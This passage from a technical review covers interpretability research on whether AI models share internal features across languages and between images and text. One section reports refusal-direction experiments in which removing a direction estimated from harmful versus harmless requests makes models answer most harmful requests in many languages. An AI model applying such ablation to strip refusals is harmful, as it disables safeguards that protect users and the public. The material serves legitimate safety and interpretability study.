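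The models that Harrasse and colleagues trained on different shares of English would allow a direct test of whether the default comes from the training data. If it does, the early switch to English should weaken as the share of English falls, while the middle layers remain shared. In the model trained without English, none of the four languages should switch earlier than the others. If German and French still switched earlier, the script they share would be a more likely cause than their share of the data. These models are probably too small to translate whole sentences, so the test would need a simpler task, such as giving the opposite of a word.

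## Whether interventions carry over between languages and modalities

A feature can be active on both English and Chinese text without affecting what the model writes in Chinese, so overlap scores can't establish that the model uses it in both languages. A stronger test is to find a direction using English text, measure how shifting the activation along it changes the output, then make the same shift while the model processes Chinese text or a picture. If the output changes in the same way, later layers must respond to that direction in both cases.

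This argument assumes that the direction represents the concept and not a quirk of the English examples, and that other directions of the same size don't have the same effect. It also assumes that the intervention doesn't change activations much more than normal processing does. Suppose positive sentiment has one direction in English and another in Javanese, with a cosine of 0.2 between them, and a push of 1 along the Javanese direction makes a text positive. A push of 5 along the English direction also moves the activation by 1 along the Javanese one, so the transfer looks complete. But it also moves the activation by 4.9 perpendicular to the Javanese direction, which may garble the text.

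Adding a direction found in English text while the model processes Chinese shows whether later layers respond to it, whereas removing it shows whether the model's processing of Chinese depends on it. Removal is also less likely to exaggerate the direction's effect, because it takes away only what was already in the model's activations.

### Patching an average of several languages

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) copied internal states between translation prompts in Llama 2 7B. They first copied the state at the last token of a German-to-Italian prompt for "book" into a French-to-Chinese prompt for "lemon". Copying it in the first 12 layers left the answer unchanged. Copying it at about layers 12 to 16 produced "limone", the Italian for "lemon", and copying it later produced "libro", the Italian for "book". The last token's state therefore encoded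 the output language at earlier layers than the concept, the same order that Qian and Scherrer found with their four donor states.

The researchers then patched the word to be translated, replacing its state with an average from five prompts in which the word for "book" was in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian. The model became more likely to give the Chinese for "book" than after a patch from a single prompt. If each language had its own incompatible representation, the average should have been a useless mixture. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages didn't help, so the gain came from mixing languages. Five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, showed the same improvement.

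Part of the gain may have come from the answer's own representation, some of which was in the average because one of the five averaged words was Chinese and so was the answer. A second experiment by Dumas and colleagues avoids this problem. The model wrote definitions from averaged states, and in the French version none of the averaged prompts contained French. The definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those the model wrote when given the word itself.

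An average can also work if the languages share only part of their representation. If the vectors for "book" in six languages all have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, the average of five has a higher cosine of 0.65 with the sixth, because averaging cancels much of what is specific to each language. The experiment is good evidence that the representations have a common part that the model can use, but it doesn't show that they are identical. It also covered only simple concepts, and the researchers suggest testing words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no direct equivalent in many languages.

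### Directions that carry their language with them

A direction extracted from prompts in one language can carry that language, as well as the concept, into other prompts. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compares two ways of extracting a relation such as "opposite of" from a model. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads that have the largest causal effect on the answer. A concept vector uses the heads whose outputs are most alike across prompts that involve the same relation, whatever their language or format.

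They tested both vectors on prompts that mixed examples of English opposites with examples of translation into French. Given "salty", Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows which tokens gained most after the researchers added each vector.

| Vector | Taken from English prompts | Taken from French prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector | "sweet", +56 points | "su", +31 points, and "dou", +27 points |
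| Concept vector | "sweet", +49 points | "sweet", +54 points |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The function vector from French prompts therefore encoded both the relation and the language, while the concept vector encoded mostly the relation. In the smaller models, function vectors made the French words only slightly more likely.

In every model, the top 20 heads for concept vectors and the top 20 for function vectors had at most four in common. Concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors when the languages matched. The parts of a model that are most neutral between languages may therefore not be the ones that contribute most to its answers.

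### Refusal in well-resourced languages

Refusal is convenient for measuring transfer because researchers can count how often a model refuses. They estimate a refusal direction by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. If removing the direction found in one language stops refusals in another, the model relies on it in both.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether removing a refusal direction found in one language also stops models from refusing in others. They used 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. Before any direction was removed, Gemma 2 9B answered between 0.4% and 7.9% of the requests in every language except Yoruba, where it answered 56.6%. The researchers then removed directions found in German, Chinese and Thai, one at a time, from three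 models. The share of requests answered rose to about 90% or more in nearly every language.

To limit general damage, the researchers rejected directions whose removal changed the models' first-token probabilities too much. Removing a random direction would also be unlikely to produce the effect across these languages, since a random direction would contain only a tiny part of a state with thousands of dimensions. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models use a direction shared by these languages.

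Adding the English direction had the opposite effect. In Gemma 2 9B, the share of prompts answered fell to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

### Refusal in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model answered in each language.

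| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The model already answered most requests in Bashkir and Tajik, which left little room for an increase. Ivanova therefore divided each change by the largest increase possible:

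$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Here *c* is the share of requests answered. By this measure, removing the English direction had 81% of the largest possible effect in Bashkir and 89% in Tajik. Removing the Bashkir or Tajik direction had little or no positive effect in either language. Ivanova concludes that these two directions don't reliably change refusal in any language tested.

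The table doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Removing the Tajik direction raised the share of requests answered from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. These changes are far larger than the measurement uncertainty. The corrected score is also unstable for Tajik, where only 8% of requests were left to change, so a shift of one percentage point moves the score by 0.125.

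A direction's failure to transfer from Bashkir is also weak evidence about whether languages share a refusal direction if the Bashkir direction was poorly estimated. The model seldom refuses in Bashkir, so the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests may contain little related to refusal. Removing the Bashkir direction even made the model refuse more often in Bashkir. The choice of layer may have contributed too. Ivanova compared directions at layer 30, where the Bashkir and English ones were almost perpendicular, but the Bashkir signal most resembled the English direction at about layers 35 to 40.

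Adding the English refusal direction cut the share of harmful requests answered from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The share also fell by slightly more than half in Yoruba, the third language in which the models rarely refuse. Later layers can evidently turn the English direction into a refusal in these languages, but harmful requests in them don't activate it strongly enough. To confirm this, researchers would need to check that the same addition doesn't make the model refuse harmless requests just as often.

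The activation may be weak because the model separates harmful from harmless requests less clearly in these languages. On a measure of this separation, English scored 0.356, Belarusian 0.169, Tajik 0.065 and Bashkir 0.046. But Wang and colleagues found that Yoruba scored higher than German in Llama 3.1 8B, even though that model answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 4% in German. Separation alone therefore can't explain why a model answers harmful requests more often in some languages than in others.

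### Sentiment in eleven languages

Refusal directions come from models trained to refuse, but Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, 2026) tested sentiment in base models, which have had no such training. They subtracted the model's average internal state for negative English words from its average for positive ones, and used the difference to steer continuations of neutral sentences in 11 languages. A continuation succeeded if it had the intended sentiment and stayed in the language of the prompt. All figures below are percentages.

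| Language | Gemma 3 4B: success | Gemma 3 4B: right sentiment | Gemma 3 4B: right language | Qwen3 4B: success | Llama 3.2 3B: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0 | 95.0 | 99.8 | 44.5 | 66.4 |
| German | 90.7 | 91.8 | 98.4 | 45.4 | 53.8 |
| Chinese | 86.8 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 53.4 | 34.3 |
| Indonesian | 82.3 | 91.0 | 89.8 | 42.9 | 38.6 |
| Basque | 54.7 | 56.0 | 96.0 | 9.2 | 19.6 |
| Hausa | 54.6 | 60.8 | 90.0 | 1.8 | 9.3 |
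| Javanese | 37.8 | 62.5 | 66.0 | 10.2 | 4.7 |
| Sundanese | 25.6 | 56.8 | 50.3 | 4.7 | 7.5 |

The low success rates have different causes in different languages. In Basque, Gemma nearly always stayed in the language but often missed the intended sentiment. In Javanese and Sundanese, it got the sentiment right about as often but also frequently switched to another language. Some of this switching may be unrelated to steering, since a small model may drift out of Javanese anyway.

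To check that the effect depended on which neurons they changed, the researchers steered only 50 prompts, each in both directions, using vectors built from all 11 languages. In Gemma, changing the chosen neurons produced the intended sentiment in 66% of Hausa texts, compared with 17% for random neurons in the same layers. For Javanese in Qwen, the figures were 27% and 12%. The choice of neurons therefore matters even in these languages, though much less in Qwen.

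Doubling the strength of the English vector did more harm than good, often making the output incoherent. The researchers suggest that the vector is too long for low-resource languages, whose own sentiment vectors are much shorter. This explanation fits the example of a push five times too large, but a push in the wrong direction would cause the same damage.

The English and Javanese sentiment vectors looked almost identical, with average cosines of 0.91 to 0.98 in the three models, yet success in Javanese ranged from 4.7% to 37.8%. Laurent and colleagues see the high cosines as a sign of a universal sentiment direction. But they calculated the cosines on whole vectors and steered only selected neurons. In Gemma, the whole vectors reached a length of over 10,000, while the part used for steering peaked at about 500. The cosines therefore mostly describe components that the researchers didn't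 use for steering.

The large components may be unrelated to sentiment. Many language models give the first token of a text a huge, nearly constant activation. If negative words split into more tokens than positive ones, averaging over each word's tokens would leave some of this constant in the difference between the two averages, in every language. Comparing only the steered neurons and leaving out the first token would show how similar the sentiment directions are.

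Vectors built from all 11 languages did slightly better than English vectors in some cases. In Gemma, success rose from 54.7% to 60.7% in Basque and from 54.6% to 58.9% in Hausa, but in Qwen it fell from 53.4% to 48.0% in Chinese. The combined vectors included words from the language being tested, so the gains may not come from a direction shared across languages.

*Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) found smaller effects, but in nearly every setting. Steering with directions from other languages raised the average rate of the intended kind of figurative language from 12.1% to 20.4%. Bengali directions worked well in other languages, but other languages' directions had little effect on Bengali text. In the refusal experiments, Bashkir directions worked poorly in other languages, but English directions worked in Bashkir. A low success rate when transferring from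 one language to another therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate in reverse.

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering vectors could change answers on a particular benchmark but might not change the model's behavior more broadly. Adding relevant context to the prompt worked well.

### Do truthfulness classifiers transfer?

Researchers have tested truthfulness mostly with probes, classifiers trained on a model's activations. A probe doesn't change the model, so even perfect transfer would show only that the activations contain similar information in both languages. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a helpful control, a second classifier trained on the wording alone and tested on the same new data. In one comparison, the wording classifier's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, while published truth probes reached 0.96 and 0.99.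 These tests measured transfer between sets of English statements, but the same control would work between languages.

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. They used the same ranking score as Balani and Panda, on which 0.5 is chance. On questions about capital cities, probes trained and tested in English averaged 0.80 across four models. The same probes scored 22% lower in German, 32% lower in Hindi, 30% lower in Bengali and 35% lower in Urdu, which puts the Urdu score at about 0.52, close to chance.

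The information was still present in the four languages other than English, where probes trained on all five languages together scored 0.67 to 0.72, almost as well as probes trained on each language separately. This score doesn't depend on a threshold, so a different threshold can't explain why the English probes failed.

However, the probes used only activations from the last layer, at the first token of the answer. Much of the activity there concerns which word to write next, and in which language. A probe trained on a middle layer might transfer better. The probes were also small neural networks, so their failure to transfer doesn't rule out a single shared direction for truth.

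Other results vary by model. *CrossHallu* (2026) found that such signals could transfer between English and Arabic in some of the six models it tested, including Phi4-mini and Ministral. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), probes for whether a sentence is grammatical worked less often across languages than within one in all five models, though the size of the drop varied greatly.

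### From images to text and from text to images

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP's image encoder, which supplies the visual input to the generative model LLaVA. Intervening on features in the encoder changed the text LLaVA wrote, while both models' weights stayed the same.

This shows that the language model can use the encoder's features, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the same features for images and text. Strengthening a dog feature in the encoder is much like adding a dog to the picture. LLaVA would write about dogs even if it had separate internal features for pictured dogs and the word "dog", as long as both led to the same answer.

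Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, derived vectors from the text-only language models on which several vision-language models are built, then used these vectors to steer the vision-language models on questions about images. Vectors based on differences between average activations worked best. On CV-Bench, a test of visual skills, accuracy rose by up to 7.3% on spatial relations and up to 3.3% on counting. Steering worked better than prompting, and the gains carried over to other datasets.

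These are the largest gains, so typical effects are smaller. Because the questions and answers are text, a vector for spatial relations could also produce gains by helping the model interpret "left of" in the question, without affecting how it represents the picture. Adding the vector only at the visual tokens, and then only at the text tokens, would show whether the gain comes from changing how the model processes the picture or the text. Testing random vectors of the same size would show how much of the gain depends on the vector's direction.

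Better accuracy is also less specific than a predictable change of answer, such as the switch from Mars to Earth in Gemma 3 4B.

### Partial transfer and the five senses of sharing

Features can be the same in five senses, and transfer is the most direct evidence for one of them, a shared causal effect. Features can share an effect only partly, so a direction taken from another language needs to be compared with the target language's own. In Belarusian, for example, removing the English refusal direction had a slightly larger effect than removing the Belarusian one. The English sentiment vector's success rate of close to 100% in English is no substitute for this comparison, because a Javanese vector might do no better in Javanese than the English one does.

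Partial transfer is weaker evidence of a shared direction. An English vector might have a weak effect in Javanese because both languages use the same direction but it affects Javanese less, or because they use two directions that partly overlap. Researchers could distinguish these cases by splitting the English vector into the part that lies along the Javanese vector and the part that doesn't, then adding each separately. If only the first part worked in Javanese, the languages would share only that component of the vector.

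An intervention can have the same effect in two languages even when the model represents inputs in them differently. Steering with the English refusal direction can cause refusals in Tajik, although harmful requests in Tajik rarely activate that direction enough to do so. Listing the active features wouldn't reveal this connection, and steering alone wouldn't show that the model seldom uses it. These experiments changed whole directions without using a feature dictionary, so they can't show whether a dictionary would have one refusal entry for both languages or one for each.

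Patching gives the best evidence that representations share a position in a circuit. When the averaged state for "book" replaced the state for a French word, later layers translated "book" into Chinese as they would have translated the French word.

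## Test-beds with known correspondences

When two measures of sharing disagree about CLIP or Gemma 3, researchers have no known answer to check them against. They can instead check the measures on a test-bed, a dataset or small model for which they know at least part of the answer in advance.

A test-bed for shared features should meet four requirements. Researchers must know which concepts correspond across languages or modalities. They must be able to control imbalances in how much data each language has and which subjects it covers. They also need a causal ground truth, meaning the output that should follow when someone changes one concept, and ideally the mechanism that produces it. Finally, the test-bed must resemble real models closely enough for its results to apply to them. This last requirement conflicts with the others because tightly controlled data look less like the text and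 pictures that real models learn from.

### English and Fake-English

The simplest way to know every correspondence between two languages is to make one a copy of the other. In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) made "Fake-English" by shifting the Unicode number of every character in English Wikipedia by a large constant. Fake-English has the grammar and content of English but shares no characters with any other language in the study.

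They used it to test whether models link languages through shared word fragments. They trained each version of BERT on two languages, taught it in one language to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on the same task in the second language. The table gives accuracy in percent. The task has three possible answers, so guessing scores about 33%.

| Test language | Paired with English | Paired with Fake-English | Fake-English, word order scrambled | Fake-English, only word frequencies kept |
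|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3 | 70.9 | 62.5 | 35.4 |
| Hindi | 60.1 | 59.6 | 43.1 | 36.3 |
| Russian | 66.4 | 65.7 | 53.6 | 34.4 |

Removing all shared fragments lowered performance by at most 1.4 percentage points. Scrambling the words in both languages lowered it much more, so BERT seems to rely mainly on structural similarity between the languages.

Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, shrank this experiment until a model could be trained in under 40 minutes on one GPU. Their text was an easy-to-read New Testament of 17,000 sentences. They created Fake-English by adding 2,048 to the number of each English token, so token 195 became token 2,243. This gave them a complete dictionary, so they could check whether the Fake-English vector closest to an English word's vector belonged to that word's counterpart. They combined such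 checks on words and sentences into a score from 0 to 1.

| Change to the experiment | Score | Perplexity on training text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 9 |
| Much larger model | 0.58 | 2 |
| Different half of the text for each language | 0.25 | 14 |
| No shared position markers, special tokens or random word swaps | 0.12 | 10 |
| Fake-English sentences reversed | 0.01 | 11 |

Reversing the sentences barely hurt the model's predictions in either language but removed nearly every link between the two, so a model can learn two languages well while barely connecting them.

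This result may partly reflect BERT's design. BERT numbers positions from the start of a sentence, so the Fake-English position that corresponds to the first English word changes with sentence length. Dufter and Schütze suggest that relative positions, which many current models use, might help. The effect was also weaker with real languages. In a larger model trained on English, German and Hindi, reversing German lowered its accuracy on the sentence task from 57% to 41%, still above chance.

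### Cloned languages in a model that writes text

Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, repeated the cloning experiment with GPT-2-style models, which predict the next word, as current language models do, instead of filling in missing words like BERT. They trained the models on 1.2 billion tokens of English books and randomly assigned each passage to one of two clones of English.

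With equal shares, the model had a perplexity of 26.1 on each clone. A model trained on only one clone, with half as much text in total, reached 25.3, so adding the second clone slightly hurt performance. With a 90/10 split, the model had a perplexity of 32.8 on the rarer clone, compared with 48.4 for a model trained on the same small amount of text alone. Having one dominant language also made the model link the two, raising the average cosine between the vocabulary vectors of matching words from 0.02 to 0.28.

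The poor result for equal shares seems to conflict with the score of 0.70 in the Bible experiment. Parallel text may explain the difference, because Dufter and Schütze's model saw every sentence in both languages, and its score dropped to 0.25 when it didn't.

Schäfer and colleagues then replaced the second clone with French. When French was rare, it still gained a little from English, but this gain disappeared with longer training. The model's internal states for a sentence and its translation were no more alike with a 90/10 split than with equal shares. Imbalance clearly affected alignment between cloned languages, but there is no evidence that it does so between English and French.

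### Synthetic facts about births and deaths

Transferring a skill between languages is different from transferring a fact. A model can work out from sentence structure which French words are verbs, but not where a particular person was born. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) built a test-bed for such facts.

The experiment uses invented people, each with a city and year of birth and a city and year of death. Each "language" is a set of sentence templates, which are strings of random words with one slot for the person's name and another for the city or year. The two languages share no template words, but names, cities and years are spelled the same in both.

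The model learns some facts, called parallel facts, from every template in both languages. It learns each of the others from some of the templates in one language. The remaining templates in that language test whether it can recall the fact when the wording changes, and the templates in the other language test whether the fact transfers. Blum and colleagues varied the share of parallel facts from 0 to 30%. Most of their models had six layers and about 2 million parameters, but models ten times smaller or larger behaved similarly.

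All the models recalled more than 99% of facts in the language they had learned them in. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%. One model transferred every year but not every city. This may be because there were 100 cities and only 20 or 30 possible years, so each city came up less often and some would by chance appear mostly in one language.

To see what distinguished the models, the researchers compared internal states just before the answer. In models that transferred poorly, there was an early phase in which sentences in the same language looked more alike than sentences stating the same fact. They summarise this with a language unification score:

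$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{sim}(X, Y)}{\text{sim}(X, X)}\right]$$

Here *X* is a set of sentences that state a fact in one language, *Y* is a set of sentences that state the same fact in the other, and sim is the average cosine similarity. If two statements of a fact have a similarity of 0.8 within a language and 0.6 across languages, the score is 0.75. Across training runs, this score had a correlation of 0.97 with transfer accuracy.

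The share of parallel facts could explain some of the correlation, because runs with more of them had both higher scores and better transfer. Comparing only runs with the same share would show how much the score itself helps predict transfer. The score is also about 1 in an untrained model, because its states hardly differ by language or by anything else. The researchers therefore multiplied the score by accuracy within a language when choosing among checkpoints.

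### When does a model keep its languages apart?

Blum and colleagues propose that two properties of the data determine whether representations unify. One is informativeness, or how much the language helps to predict the answer. Suppose all 100 cities are equally common, but each appears in only one of two languages, 50 in each. A model that has learned no facts predicts the right city 1% of the time, or 2% if it uses the language. That improvement is easy to learn early, so training can push the model to represent the language strongly before it learns who was born where.

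To test this, they took data with few or no parallel facts and added facts about new people. In one version, they placed the new facts so that each city and year became equally common in both languages. In the other, they added the same facts to whichever language already mentioned that city or year more. Transfer was consistently worse in the second version. Evening out the content improved transfer even when the languages had no facts in common.

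The other property is extractability, or how easily the model can tell which language it is reading. In the basic version, almost any single word identifies the language. The researchers switched to a model that reads text letter by letter, which makes the language harder to recognise, and then wrote one language in capitals to make it easier again. For the same share of parallel facts, transfer was better when both languages used lower case. Only the capitals differed, so this is good evidence that an obvious difference in script can keep the model from sharing facts between languages.

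Changing the data in these experiments changed both the representations and the transfer, so the experiments don't prove that separate representations cause the failure to transfer. Researchers could test that by removing the language direction from a model that transfers poorly and checking whether it then recalls facts from the other language.

Spelling the answers identically may also have made unification easier. In Schäfer and colleagues' clones, the language of a passage is unrelated to its subject, yet models trained on equal amounts of each clone kept them separate. Knowing the language was still useful, because it determined the vocabulary of every following word. Real languages fall between the two cases, since a model has to write "Αθήνα" in Greek and "Athens" in English but can write a year the same way in both. Blum and colleagues say their main findings don't depend on this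 simplification, but the results with clones give some reason to doubt this.

They also looked for the same pattern in four real models, including Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. For facts asked in English and another language, answers were more consistent when the two languages shared more tokens in the tokenizer, with an average correlation of 0.69. However, languages that share tokens with English also tend to share its script and much of its history. Shared vocabulary explained 33% of the variation in accuracy when the starting language was English, but less than 1% when it was Japanese or Chinese.

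Blum and colleagues cite K and colleagues as finding shared vocabulary helpful, but K and colleagues concluded that it plays a negligible role. The two results are compatible if structure is enough to transfer a skill, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, while transferring arbitrary facts depends more on whether the model treats the languages as one.

### What other test-beds can show

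Several studies described earlier used test-beds of other kinds, and each kind lacks at least one of the four requirements.

| Test-bed | What researchers know to correspond | Control over imbalance | Causal ground truth | Resemblance to real models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic embeddings | Every feature direction | Complete | None, because no model produces an output | Low |
| Cloned languages and synthetic facts | Every word or fact | Complete | Right answers, but not the mechanism | Low |
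| Small models trained on chosen languages | Translated passages, where there are any | Share of each language | Right answers for some prompts | Moderate |
| Parallel sentences | Whole sentences | None over the model's training | None | Complete |
| Matched image and text tasks | Whole questions | None over the model's training | Right answers, but not the mechanism | Complete |

Of these test-beds, only synthetic embeddings, such as those Lee and colleagues used, let researchers measure how far a dictionary's directions are from the true ones. But they can't show whether CLIP arranges its features in the same way. Lee and colleagues' mathematical model also makes concepts appear independently of one another, whereas in real data surfboards and waves tend to appear together. That independence removes one of the main ways matching by co-activation can go wrong.

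Training small models on chosen mixtures can show whether a pattern depends on English, as in Harrasse and colleagues' model without English. But researchers don't control every correspondence in natural text. Some of the Arabic features Harrasse and colleagues found linked "qalb" ("heart") with an older sense of "change". Someone checking the features against a simple bilingual dictionary would count that as a mistake, although the connection is real. Training the models and their transcoders also took thousands of GPU-hours, and the researchers haven't fully tested how much the results vary with the random seed.

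Parallel sentences work with any model, including the largest. A common choice is FLORES+, the collection of professional translations used in Karne's Serbian experiment. Researchers can use it to show that two texts with the same meaning activate many of the same features, but it doesn't specify which features should match, so a low overlap could come from the model, the dictionary or the translation. Whether two sentences mean the same thing is also partly a matter of judgement. Agreement between the pairs of native speakers who checked Karne's paraphrases was 1 for English, 0.87 for Russian and 0.63 for Serbian, where 1 is perfect agreement.

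Nikankin and colleagues used matched tasks to test whether a model uses the same components to count objects in a picture and in a list. But matched tasks don't establish what should happen inside the model, so there is no known correct value to compare an overlap of 18% with.

### Do interpretability benchmarks cover languages and images?

Two of the main benchmarks for comparing methods on fixed tasks appeared in 2025. Neither 2025 version had a track for images or for sharing between languages.

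*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for finding circuits and methods for finding variables. The tasks, all in text, are completing a sentence with the right name, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. The benchmark tests a claim about a variable by checking whether a swap changes the model's answer as predicted. For example, "17 + 25" requires carrying a one and "30 + 47" doesn't. If a method has found where the model stores the carry, copying that part from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

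This test would be easy to extend across languages and modalities. A researcher could copy the carry from a sum written in Chinese, or from a picture of one, and check for the same wrong answer. This would test for a shared effect more strictly than most steering experiments do, because it predicts one specific output.

MIB also includes a model trained to use a known circuit, so its developers can check methods against the truth. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it. The best method reached 0.81. Exact activation patching of each connection scored only 0.28, although it was the best method on the same task in GPT-2. The researchers ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain the low score. Still, the known circuit was useful because the GPT-2 results alone would have made this method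 look reliable.

Sparse autoencoder features were no better than the model's ordinary dimensions at isolating variables. Methods trained on the variable itself did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial further gains from methods with nonlinear components in a competition based on MIB. In a multilingual version of MIB, however, a flexible method might learn to convert a French variable into an English one by itself, making two separate features look like one.

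*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scores more than 200 sparse autoencoder dictionaries on eight measures. One measure tests whether single features can classify text, and one of its tasks is to identify the language of European Parliament speeches. A dictionary with a clean French feature can do well on this task even if it has separate dog features for English and French.

SAEBench also measures feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing in some cases that a more specific feature covers. This can make shared features look language-specific. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for dogs in any language and another for the word "chien". The dog feature is redundant whenever the "chien" feature fires, so training for sparsity favours a dog feature that fires on all mentions of dogs except "chien". Someone comparing active features would wrongly conclude that the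 model represents dogs separately in French, when the dictionary created the separation. SAEBench measures absorption using the first letters of words, and a version with translations could estimate how many language-specific features arise in this way.

Karne's 2026 dataset comes closer to a multilingual benchmark because Karne published it for testing other feature-level methods too. It has no images or causal tests.

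### An illustrative design with pictures and two languages

None of the test-beds described here combines images, several languages and a known mechanism. The following design is only an illustration of one that might, and its numbers are invented.

The world contains 24 shapes in eight colours, and a program draws pictures of them. Two artificial languages, A and B, each have their own word for every shape and colour. Each shape also has five invisible yes-or-no properties, such as whether it floats, which allow 32 combinations, so every shape can have a different one. A model could then learn that a word in A and a word in B mean the same shape from the properties described in sentences, even if no picture connects the two words.

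For six of the shapes, pictures never appear with descriptions in language B, which makes up either 50% or 5% of the text. The researchers also vary whether the two languages mention each shape equally often and whether they use the same alphabet. These three choices give eight versions of the data, and five random seeds for each would make 40 models. If each model took 40 minutes to train, as in the Bible experiment, the total would be about 27 GPU-hours, though pictures would probably slow training. The models should have around 12 layers, since Harrasse and colleagues' four-layer models had no distinct shared stage in the middle.

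The cloned-language results predict that language B would be linked more closely to A if it were rare than if it were as common as A. Blum and colleagues' account predicts that separate alphabets and different favourite shapes would prevent links between the languages. Varying B's frequency, the alphabets and the favourite shapes would show which effect is stronger when both are present.

The main question is whether a picture of a shape and its word in language A activate one shared feature or two linked ones. If there are two, the picture activates a picture feature, which activates the word feature a few layers later.

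| Measurement | One shared feature | Two linked features |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the directions found from pictures and from words | About the same as between two dictionaries trained on the same data | Larger |
| Attribution graph for a question about a picture | No step from a picture feature to a word feature | Such a step |
| Removing the word direction, then training a classifier to recognise the shape in the picture's activations | Close to chance | Still accurate |
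| Adding the picture direction in layers after the link | Changes the answer | Little effect |
| Training the model on a new fact in A, then asking about it with a picture | The fact transfers | The fact may transfer too |

The last row shows why successful transfer doesn't prove that a picture and a word share one feature. If a separate picture feature reliably activates the word feature, a fact attached to the word is also available from the picture.

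Partial overlap makes the other rows harder to interpret. If the picture and word directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, removing one leaves 60% of the other's length. A classifier could still recognise the shape, and the test would suggest separate features even though the directions are mostly the same.

The researchers would therefore need control models with a mechanism they had imposed, as in MIB's model with a known circuit. For a shared feature, they could swap activations along one chosen direction between a picture and a sentence during training, and reward the model for giving the answer that the swap implies. For linked features, they could do the same with two directions and a fixed step between them. They could build controls in which the two directions have a cosine of 0, 0.5 or 0.8, record the result of each measurement on each control, and discard any measurement that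 can't tell the controls apart.

A measurement that passed would still have been tested only on data where every word has exactly one translation and every picture shows one clean object. The same program could draw pictures for Gemma 3, with captions in English and in both Serbian scripts. Researchers would not know the true mechanism in Gemma 3, but they could check whether the measurements still agree with one another as they did in the controls.
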